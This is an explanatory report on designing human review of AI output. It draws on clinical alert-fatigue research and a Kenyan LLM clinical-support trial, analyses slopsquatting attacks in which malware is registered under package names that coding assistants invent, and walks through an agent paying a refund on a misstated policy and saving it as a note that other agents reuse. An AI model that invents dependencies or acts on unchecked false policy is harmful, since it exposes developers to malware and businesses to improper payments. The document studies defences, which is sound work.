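In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of warnings. Expert reviewers considered 29.4 to 100 per cent of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study. An override could be appropriate if, for example, the clinician planned to monitor the patient or knew that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For drug interaction warnings, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent, which is too wide for an average to mean much.

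*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, someone was already dealing with the problem or the warning was irrelevant to that patient.

Suppose one doctor reads eleven such warnings carefully, acts on the one that matters and overrides the other ten. Another dismisses all eleven unread. Their override rates are similar, at 91 and 100 per cent, even though only the first doctor caught the real problem. A company that tracks how often its reviewers approve an LLM's answers will have the same difficulty, because a high approval rate may mean that the answers are good or that nobody is reading them.

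### More reminders, less acceptance

Warnings could wear people down in at least two ways. Clinicians may get too many at once to pick out the useful ones, or they may gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings.

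The typical clinician accepted about 19 per cent of the reminders. Acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepted 20 per cent would be expected to accept 14 per cent with one more reminder per visit and about 10 per cent with two more.

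The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, and clinicians did not respond less to six new reminders over the months. These results favour the first explanation and suggest that the number of flags in a single task matters more than how busy the person is overall. Because over a quarter of the reminders were repeats, the results also strengthen the case for grouping LLM answers that make the same claim.

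However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients or differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of the reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research that found no link between the number of warnings and the override rate. The study's estimates are a reason to expect attention to fall as flags increase, but the drop could be much smaller or larger in another workplace.

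### Severity tiers and hard stops

Hospitals can also sort warnings by severity and interrupt clinicians only for the serious ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed the warnings in tiers and the other showed them all alike. Across 71,350 warnings, clinicians complied with 29 per cent at the tiered hospital and 10 per cent at the other. For the most severe warnings, the rates were 100 and 34 per cent, respectively.

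The 100 per cent figure does not measure attention, because the tiered hospital used a hard stop for these warnings, which blocked the order until the clinician gave up one of the two drugs. The result for moderately severe warnings is better evidence that tiers help people notice what matters. Clinicians complied with 29 per cent of those at the tiered hospital and 10 per cent at the other, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

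Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change, replacing its own record system with a commercial one in 2015. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) describe the changes in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. The old system had strong tiers. It blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason before allowing moderately dangerous ones, and showed the mildest warnings without interrupting. In the new system, as the hospital set it up, every warning interrupted, none blocked the order, and a clinician could dismiss a whole batch with one click.

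Under the new system, interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 drug orders. Acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100 to 8.4 per cent, and of medium ones from 29.3 to 7.5 per cent. The new system warned about many more drug combinations, some of them trivial, but that can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for combinations that both systems warned about. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, it fell from 31.7 to 17.9 per cent.

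The hospital then hid the mildest warnings, which halved the interruptions. Acceptance of the most severe warnings rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 per cent. Wright and colleagues conclude that the design of the warnings mattered more than their number. The new system also showed warnings later, when the clinician had done most of the work and was about to sign the order. Reviewers of LLM answers may be in a similar position if a flag appears only after they have edited a draft and are ready to send it.

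Labelling warnings as severe doesn't help much if the labels are often wrong. At the large teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of the 38,409 warnings that the system classed as very severe. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of them. When pharmacists reviewed the overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent, so most of the time the prescribers were probably right and the classification was wrong.

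### When serious errors are rare

People also get worse at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when a target was present in half the searches, and 30 per cent when one was present in only 1 per cent of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In the terms used for reviewers, the detection rate (d) fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

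*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared people who searched for targets present in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Checking a paragraph against a source is a different task from searching an image, so the exact percentages won't transfer.

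The effect doesn't make a more accurate model less safe, because the reviewer misses a larger share of far fewer errors. With Wolfe's figures, a reviewer would miss an average of 3.5 errors in 100 items containing 50, and 0.3 in 100 items containing one. Safety does suffer when errors become rarer only because the triage rule sends more harmless answers to review. The application then produces as many errors as before, and the reviewer is more likely to miss each one.

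### An LLM that interrupts the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses an LLM to check its clinicians' work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, and its effect on nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

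An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The new version runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees a tick.
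- Yellow means moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged, so this is not a hard stop.

Penda set the thresholds mainly by putting examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, had to trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's medical history also triggered red alerts at first, but Penda relaxed that rule. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much. The thresholds therefore depended on both the possible harm and how much clinicians could do.

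Small design faults also added to the load on clinicians. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off another check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Clinicians also needed the green tick, because without it they waited to see whether a warning was coming.

Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the software. For the others, the software ran the same checks without showing the results. Independent doctors rated a sample of visits and found that, after an initial trial month, clinicians with access made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than the others.

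During that first month the tool achieved much less. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning the model's last check still found a serious problem. The rate started at 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts did hardly better than those who couldn't. Their treatment errors were only 4.3 per cent lower, which could be chance. Penda then fixed delays in the software, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to about 20 per cent in the group with access and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other. The colours were the same throughout, so much of the improvement probably came from faster software and closer management. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest.

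The colours ranked visits in the right order but were far from reliable at separating visits with errors from those without. Doctors found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits whose treatment check ended in red, 54 per cent of those that ended in yellow and 34 per cent of those that ended in green. Pairs of doctors agreed only weakly on which treatments were wrong (kappa 0.22), so these rates are uncertain. Still, a clinic that sent only the red visits to a second doctor would miss many errors in visits marked green. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that a yellow alert about a baby's heart rate led to the discovery of a heart defect, after the clinician had thought the baby had a cold.

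### The later trial

A randomised trial followed at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) counted treatment failures within 14 days, including unresolved symptoms that brought patients back, unplanned emergency care and harm from missed diagnoses or wrong prescriptions. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

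The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Perhaps many of the errors they avoided would not have made anyone worse within two weeks.

The trial also gives the best evidence on how people respond to an LLM's most serious warnings. A panel of doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 per cent, partly followed 57.3 per cent and did not follow 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

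Refusals account for at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions. In the other 484 or more, the clinician had followed at least some of the advice. Many of these would appear as successes in a log that recorded only whether the clinician changed something. Reviewers of LLM answers can fail in the same way if they correct one sentence of a flagged answer and send the rest.

### What checking costs in time

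In the earlier Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. If the difference in medians is close to the average difference, each treatment error avoided took about 48 minutes of extra clinician time, though that time also helped prevent other kinds of error. In the later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but Agweyu and colleagues analysed consultation length only afterwards. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to act on the alerts. Clinicians who only partly follow an alert may also spend less time on it.

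In the earlier study, the software made about 155,000 checks over some 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit. Without the colours, clinicians would have had to read all of them. Some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue.

These recent measurements cover clinicians who read an LLM's comments on their own work. They don't establish how long a person needs to check an LLM's answer to someone else, and that time would vary a lot between a refund rule and a drug dose. Any organisation planning a review team has to measure the checking time for its own answers.

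### Five hundred reviews a day

Suppose an application produces 10,000 answers a day and the triage rule flags 5 per cent of them, so 500 go to review. At six minutes each, they need 50 hours of work. Four reviewers who can each read for six hours a day have 24 hours between them, enough for 240 answers, which leaves 260 unreviewed every day. By the end of a five-day week, 1,300 would be waiting, more than the team could clear the following week even if no new ones arrived.

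If the reviewers read all 500 answers instead, they have just under three minutes for each. Suppose 80 contain serious errors and the other 420, or 84 per cent, are harmless. A reviewer then sees about five harmless answers for every dangerous one. That is a better ratio than in the study of older patients' drug warnings, where ten in eleven warnings needed no action.

The table compares some ways to handle this queue. As in the report's first example, the 10,000 answers contain 100 serious errors, so a rule that flags 80 of those errors has a triage recall (r) of 0.8. The detection rates are assumptions, chosen to fall as reading time falls.

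| What the organisation does | Minutes per answer | Serious errors read | Detection rate (d) | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires enough people to read all 500 properly | 6 | 80 | 0.6 | 48 | 52 |
| Has four people read 240 in order of arrival and releases the rest | 6 | 38 | 0.6 | 23 | 77 |
| Has four people read all 500 quickly | 2.9 | 80 | 0.4 | 32 | 68 |
| Widens the rule to flag 1,000 and has four people read them all | 1.4 | 90 | 0.3 | 27 | 73 |
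| Has four people read the 240 most dangerous first and releases the rest | 6 | 64 | 0.6 | 38 | 62 |

Reading everything quickly works better here than reading about half the queue properly and releasing the rest, as long as the quick reading's detection rate stays above 0.288. The team can read only 48 per cent of the queue at full length, with a detection rate of 0.6, which gives 0.288 across the whole queue. If reviewers need several minutes just to open the right source, the quick reading's detection rate could easily fall below that, making it the worse option.

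Widening the triage rule raises r from 0.8 to 0.9, but the additional 500 flagged answers contain just ten serious errors, and the reviewers now have less than a minute and a half for each answer. At a detection rate of 0.3, they catch 27 errors instead of 32. The wider rule helps only if d stays above about 0.36, so an organisation needs to measure d as well as r to know whether the change is an improvement.

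The last row assumes that the software ranks answers well enough for the top 240 to contain 64 of the 80 flagged errors. I have assumed nothing else about how it produces the ranking. Reading down a ranked list until time runs out works like a narrower triage rule that adjusts to the number of staff. If the ranking were no better than chance, this would give the same result as reading in order of arrival.

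Adding staff produces the best result, but 52 errors still get through. The team would need nine people rather than eight, and nine would have only 54 hours for 50 hours of work, so they too would fall behind on a day with 600 flagged answers.

### Assigning answers within the reviewers' limits

A single ranked list doesn't account for differences between reviewers. In learning to defer, software learns from past decisions when to leave a case to the model and when to send it to a person. In the simplest version, the software sends a person every case that the person is more likely than the model to get right, which can give one reviewer far more work than they can do in a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for settings where errors have different costs and several experts each have a limited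 workload.

The basic problem can be written in a few lines. Let cᵢⱼ be the expected harm if answer i goes to reviewer j, with j = 0 meaning that the software releases it without review. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the software chooses that option and 0 if it does not. The objective is to

minimise the sum of cᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ over all answers and options

Each answer must get exactly one option, and no reviewer j may get more than Kⱼ answers, the number that person can read properly in a day.

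In the following invented example, a pharmacist and a nurse have three answers to review, and each has time for only one. The figures are points of expected harm.

| Answer | Release unread | Pharmacist | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Drug interaction | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| Side effects | 30 | 10 | 25 |

The pharmacist is the better reviewer for all three answers but can take only one. If the software assigns answers in the order listed, the pharmacist gets the dose, the nurse gets the interaction and nobody reads the answer about side effects, for a total expected harm of 20 + 70 + 30 = 120. The best assignment gives the dose to the nurse and the interaction to the pharmacist, which lowers the total to 60 + 10 + 30 = 100. The dose goes to the weaker reviewer even though it is the most dangerous answer to release, because the pharmacist's advantage is larger on the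 interaction.

A method like this needs good estimates of how often each reviewer misses each kind of error, which most organisations don't have. The quotas also have to reflect how many answers a reviewer can check carefully, because the formula uses the same miss rate for the first answer and the last. If a manager sets the quota at 125 a day because that clears the queue, the software will assign 125 without allowing for any drop in care. And when answers arrive throughout the day, the software has to keep some of the pharmacist's time free for dangerous ones that haven't arrived yet.

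### Fewer flags

Removing unimportant flags, the obvious remedy, has a drawback, as the drug warnings show. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that stopped warning about drug interactions of intermediate severity. The share of drug orders that produced any warning fell from 25.6 to 16.0 per cent, and acceptance of warnings rose from 5.3 to 7.4 per cent.

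The number of accepted warnings fell, however. Among orders that produced a single warning, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction warnings in the five months before the change and 175 of 4,461 in the five months after. The acceptance rate nearly doubled, while the number of cancelled orders fell by more than half. Some of the missing cancellations may have been unnecessary, but the hospital did not measure harm to patients, so nobody can tell how many mattered. Clinicians also did not pay more attention to other warnings, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 per cent.

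So an organisation should check which flags it is removing before it counts a higher acceptance rate as success. The safest flags to cut are repeats and those that experts agree reviewers are right to dismiss. A narrower rule could also give reviewers enough time to read the rest properly, but the experience in Boston and Baltimore suggests that their attention won't recover fully by itself.

### Planted test items

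Another way to counter rarity is to put known errors in the queue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to help people find rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets, and feedback on whether people had been right, improved detection of the rare ones. These bursts also increased false alarms. In an LLM application, that would mean reviewers delay or spoil more correct answers.

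This suggests that a short practice session with feedback would be better than a few test errors scattered through the day. Scattered test errors are still useful for measurement, because the organisation knows the right answer to each. If the four reviewers' 240 daily answers included 24 test errors, a five-day week would produce 120 test results. A measured detection rate of 60 per cent would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

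Those 24 items take up a tenth of the team's time. If the reviewers would otherwise have read 24 real answers with the usual mix of errors, d must rise from 0.6 to about 0.67 for them to catch as many real errors as before. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot absurd drug doses may still miss a plausible dose for the wrong patient. The software must also keep planted answers from reaching users.

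Asking reviewers whether they feel tired is not a reliable way to tell whether they are still checking answers. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Similarly, a reviewer who approves every answer without reading it might report no fatigue.

### Rotation

If reviewers miss rare errors mainly because their minds wander, shorter turns at the queue should help. Dewis and colleagues' finding supports that reasoning, but they studied attention during a search task, not work schedules. There is also some reason for caution, because Ancker and colleagues found that the clinicians with the most visits accepted no fewer reminders than the others. But they counted visits per year, so they couldn't tell whether acceptance changes late in a shift.

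Rotation is easy to try where reviewers have other work to do. It adds no reading time, so four people taking turns can still read only 240 answers properly. Each change of reviewer also takes a few minutes, and moving a pharmacist to billing questions for variety would waste the knowledge that makes them a good reviewer. A team could plant errors to compare detection rates early and late in a shift before deciding how long the turns should be.

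### Holding answers when the queue is full

An organisation also has to decide what the software does with an answer that nobody has had time to read. If the software releases it, answers go out unreviewed on the busiest days, even though nobody decided to drop the review. Holding the answer keeps unread errors from getting out but makes the user wait. The nearest evidence that holding works comes from the hospital that Paterno and colleagues studied, where hard stops prevented clinicians from going ahead with the most dangerous combinations, however tired or busy they were.

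A doctor who meets a hard stop on a drug order can still choose another drug, but a patient whose answer is held for review may be left with nothing. It is also dangerous to delay a correct reply telling someone to go to hospital. The software therefore needs to offer something safe in the meantime, such as the official policy, a stated time by which a person will reply, or an emergency number. For a traveller like Moffatt, a link to the airline's fare rules would have been better than a wrong answer or silence.

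Holding every answer would also bring back the backlog of 260 a day. Holding is sustainable only for a group small enough to review in full, so the organisation has to choose the answers whose release would do more harm than a delay. If 100 of the 500 answers were in this group, the four reviewers would spend ten hours on them and have 14 hours left, enough to review 140 of the other 400. The software could then release the remaining 260 with a clear notice that nobody has checked them, or withhold them and offer only the official source.

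Staff will be tempted to get around a control that stops their work. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled or avoided alarms after earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. A manager with hundreds of customers waiting could do much the same by raising the threshold for review until the queue can be cleared in a day. The software should record every such change and how many answers were released unread because of it, and someone other than that manager should have to approve the change.

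## Software packages that do not exist

An overloaded review team would have less to read if software answered the questions that only require a lookup. Coding assistants are a good test of this idea because they sometimes get software package names wrong, and public lists of those names exist.

A package is code published for others to reuse, for example to read PDF files or draw charts. Python developers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. They type a command with the package's name, and an installer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that PyPI had about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million in July 2026. Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

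### From an invented name to an attack

Package names follow loose conventions, so a model can easily invent a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Aikido, a security company, describes how a model combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into react-codeshift, which did not exist. The mistake is often obvious immediately. In an example from Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, ChatGPT suggested installing starlette-reverse-proxy to fix an error, and the installation failed because PyPI had no such package.

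OWASP warns that attackers could test popular coding assistants to find package names the assistants repeatedly invent, then publish malicious packages under those names. If a developer tries to install one of these packages, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this (*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, 2026). It is a play on typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names.

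### The first large measurement

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7 per cent were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open models, which anyone can download and run.

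Only about 7 per cent of the output contained an install command. The researchers got the other names by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, so developers might never have tried to install some of the invented packages.

To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs ones that models repeat. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43 per cent of the prompts and never for 39 per cent. Comparing several answers to the same prompt, as OWASP recommended in 2023, would therefore miss many of these errors.

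The researchers also tried three remedies on two open models. Retrieval added the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. In self-checking, the model checked its own suggestions and tried again if it labeled one invalid. Fine-tuning retrained the model on earlier answers from which the researchers had removed the invented names.

| Share of package names that were invented | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
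|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most by far, but DeepSeek's score on a standard test of whether code works fell from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent. CodeLlama's fell from 19.6 to 16.4 per cent. For DeepSeek this is a bad trade, because a developer would get fewer invented package names, which a lookup can catch, but many more errors that a lookup would miss.

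### Models of 2026

Those rates are out of date. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini). The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8 per cent, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones.

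The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names only from install commands and the lines where code loads a package. Churilov also left out agents that can search for packages as they work, which may invent fewer names. Stronger models have come out since then.

Small models that people run on their own machines still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7 per cent of their Python packages. Retrieval cut this to 11.5 per cent.

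The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of four companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of them, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers out.

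Churilov had also accidentally left the list of shared names public for those six months. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1 per cent in each case. The study could have detected only a large difference between the two rates, but attackers evidently did not register the published names in large numbers.

### PhantomRaven and the evidence of harm

PhantomRaven is the best-documented campaign that researchers have linked to package names invented by LLMs. Koi Security, which monitors software packages, reported in October 2025 that one person had published 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. One was called unused-imports, a name similar to that of the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

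Koi Security inferred from such names that the publisher was exploiting AI suggestions. It also said that victims had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but its report doesn't show an assistant recommending one. People also shorten names, and Misal and Raj (2026), who describe 88 later packages in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, suggest that the publisher was relying on developers to leave out a prefix for some of them.

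The harm is also less clear than the first report implied. The code collected email addresses and details of developers' computers and build systems, but Misal and Raj say it does not appear to have taken any passwords or keys. The publisher told them it was security research. The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike had not seen the data for sale. The publisher apparently used the break-ins to claim rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws, and described compromising one machine. PhantomRaven collected data from people without their consent, but nobody has shown how many of them, if any, were following a model's advice.

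Two demonstrations, neither of which did any damage, give better evidence that people and software act on invented names. Aikido recounts that a researcher, Lanyado, published a harmless package under the invented name huggingface-cli, which got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift before an attacker could, and found that AI agents were already trying to use it.

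Press reports can make the attack look more common than it is. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, linked a wave of malicious packages in August 2026 to AI hallucinations. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) covers the same campaign without mentioning hallucination. The attacker seems to have generated the package names automatically from recurring terms. One package was called dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery, a name no assistant is likely to suggest.

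### Reading the code and looking up the name

The name of a nonexistent package looks ordinary in suggested code, so reading the code more slowly wouldn't help a developer much. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) gives the example of a 400-line change that passes its automatic tests and includes one new line naming a package.

Opening the package may not help either. PhantomRaven's packages contained only a script that printed "Hello, world!", and the installer fetched the harmful code from another server. A suspicious reviewer might have noticed that a supposed tool for tidying code did nothing else. But a web search could have reassured them. A security executive quoted in the AI Incident Database says Google's AI summaries often praise such packages by repeating the packages' own descriptions.

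A quick registry lookup reliably detects unregistered package names. The installer makes the same check, so a missing package would fail to install anyway. The main advantage of a separate lookup is that it can catch the name before anyone copies it into a project or its instructions, since an attacker could register it later.

The lookup passes an invented name once someone has registered it. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 300 of which each contain one invented name, and about 1 per cent of those names are now registered. The lookup flags 297 answers and passes three. Only the invented packages named in those three could contain an attacker's code, and a determined attacker would register the names that come up most often.

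Lookups also raise false alarms. In Python, the name used in the code can differ from the package's name, so a simple check may report correct code as an error. Churilov's earlier versions made this mistake. Correcting it, along with some smaller problems, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

A model can also name a real package that is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The package that does this is tabula-py, while tabula formats text tables and was last updated by its author in 2012.

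Churilov's rates leave out such cases because they count any package that already existed as real. They therefore miss many hallucinations by small models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the package names these models hallucinated were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Checking whether a package exists on PyPI would not catch any of these.

*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to check package names while the model is writing, which aims to eliminate invented packages entirely. If such a tool accepts any name in the public registry, it will also miss packages that exist but are the wrong ones. It might even lead a model to replace a nonexistent name, which fails visibly, with the name of a wrong package that exists.

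### Controls for names that exist

The strictest option is an approved list, where the installer refuses any package the organisation has not already accepted. This would have blocked PhantomRaven's packages unless someone had approved them. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists more effective than lookups, but blunt and in constant need of updating.

Approved packages can also become malicious. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that hackers put malware into packages that developers already trusted. Pinning helps because the project records the exact version it uses, so a compromised update isn't installed until someone chooses to upgrade.

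Pinning a package's version can't correct a bad first choice, and PhantomRaven shows that it doesn't always prevent the code from changing. Part of each PhantomRaven package came from an outside web address, so the publisher could change the code without releasing a new version, and did so in March 2026 to remove the data collection. A rule against code from outside the registry would have blocked these packages from the start.

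Package age and download counts are signals that are easy to check. An organisation might refuse packages less than two weeks old, to give security companies time to find malware. But Tabula would pass any age limit, and when Misal and Raj published their report on March 10, 2026, 81 of their 88 packages were still on npm, and all of them were at least 20 days old.

Provenance records show which source code and build system produced a package. They make it harder to impersonate a known publisher, but a malicious publisher can have accurate records too. The systems that support these records can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in the system that lets npm accept releases directly from a project's build service.

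The next table compares how the controls handle four kinds of problem. The entries follow from how each control works, because neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov tested developers.

| Control | Name nobody has registered | New malware under an invented name | Old package, wrong for the task | Poisoned update to a trusted package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole change | Unlikely to catch it | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
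| Registry lookup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minimum age | Yes | Until the time is up | No | Only if it covers new versions |
| Approved list | Yes | Yes, unless someone approves it | Only if not approved for another use | No |
| Pinned version | No | No | No | Until someone upgrades |
| Person examines new packages only | Yes | Often | Often | No |

The last row depends on software to find the new packages. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a week of 400 lines each, and 20 of them add a package. Searching for bad names by hand would mean reading 80,000 lines. If software lists the 20 packages and 15 are on the approved list, a person has five to examine, which takes less than two hours at 20 minutes each. Nobody has to rate severity first, because software can detect a new package without assessing whether it is dangerous.

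Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, gives a second-hand account of a check like this at the software firm Softjourn, where a person examines every package an AI recommends. An engineer stopped before installing one because its source page was only a few days old and almost nobody had downloaded it, and the package turned out to be malicious. This is a single anecdote, and software could have detected both warning signs. The engineer's time would be better spent on packages that look normal by those measures.

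### What a registry cannot confirm

Software should check answers first where it can query an authoritative source, and people should review only what it can't settle. But a source may be authoritative on some questions and not others. PyPI can confirm that a package name exists, but anyone can register a name, so its existence is no evidence that the package is safe. An official case-law database is safer in this respect because outsiders can't add invented cases to it.

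Registry data can't show whether a package suits the task. Tabula exists, has a long history and may be safe, so it could pass every automatic check and still be useless for reading PDFs. Running the code would expose that mistake, but not a malicious copy of the right package that also did the job. Harmful code in such a copy might also run before the test does, so these tests belong on an isolated machine.

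A reviewer can settle most of these cases by finding the project that does the job and copying the install command from that project's documentation. Documentation from other projects that use the package is less reliable, as Alibaba's instructions showed. The reviewer can also ask whether the team needs the package at all, since a few lines of the team's own code may do the same work.

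## Approving the actions of AI agents

A developer who takes a coding assistant's advice still has to type the install command, but an agent can run it. Other agents can pay refunds, delete records or change a customer's account. Many agents ask a person for permission first. The request is often only a line or two long, and the person has to decide from it whether the action is safe and whether the agent's reasons for it are true.

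### How a false policy becomes a payment

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. A customer asks for a refund on a $180 jacket that arrived 45 days ago, and the shop's support agent gets the policy wrong. The table shows how the error develops and where a check could stop it.

| Step | What happens | Check that could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes that the shop accepts returns for 60 days | Software compares the number with the policy document |
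| 2 | The agent calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the reason "within return window" | The tool reads the delivery date from the order system and counts the days itself |
| 3 | An employee gets a request to approve the refund | The screen shows the delivery date and the policy beside the agent's reason |
| 4 | The tool pays and reports "refund successful" | Too late for this payment, though a daily limit can cap the total |
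| 5 | The agent saves a note that the shop refunds within 60 days | The software rejects notes about policy that don't cite the policy document |
| 6 | Another agent reads the note and refunds more customers | That agent looks up the policy instead of relying on notes |

The message "refund successful" is accurate because the payment went through. But later steps use it as confirmation that the refund was right, so by step 6 the false policy has a record of successful use. The check at step 2 is the easiest, since the tool only has to compare 45 with 30. An employee at step 3 can make the same comparison if the screen shows the date. If it shows only "$180, within return window", the employee has no basis for disagreeing.

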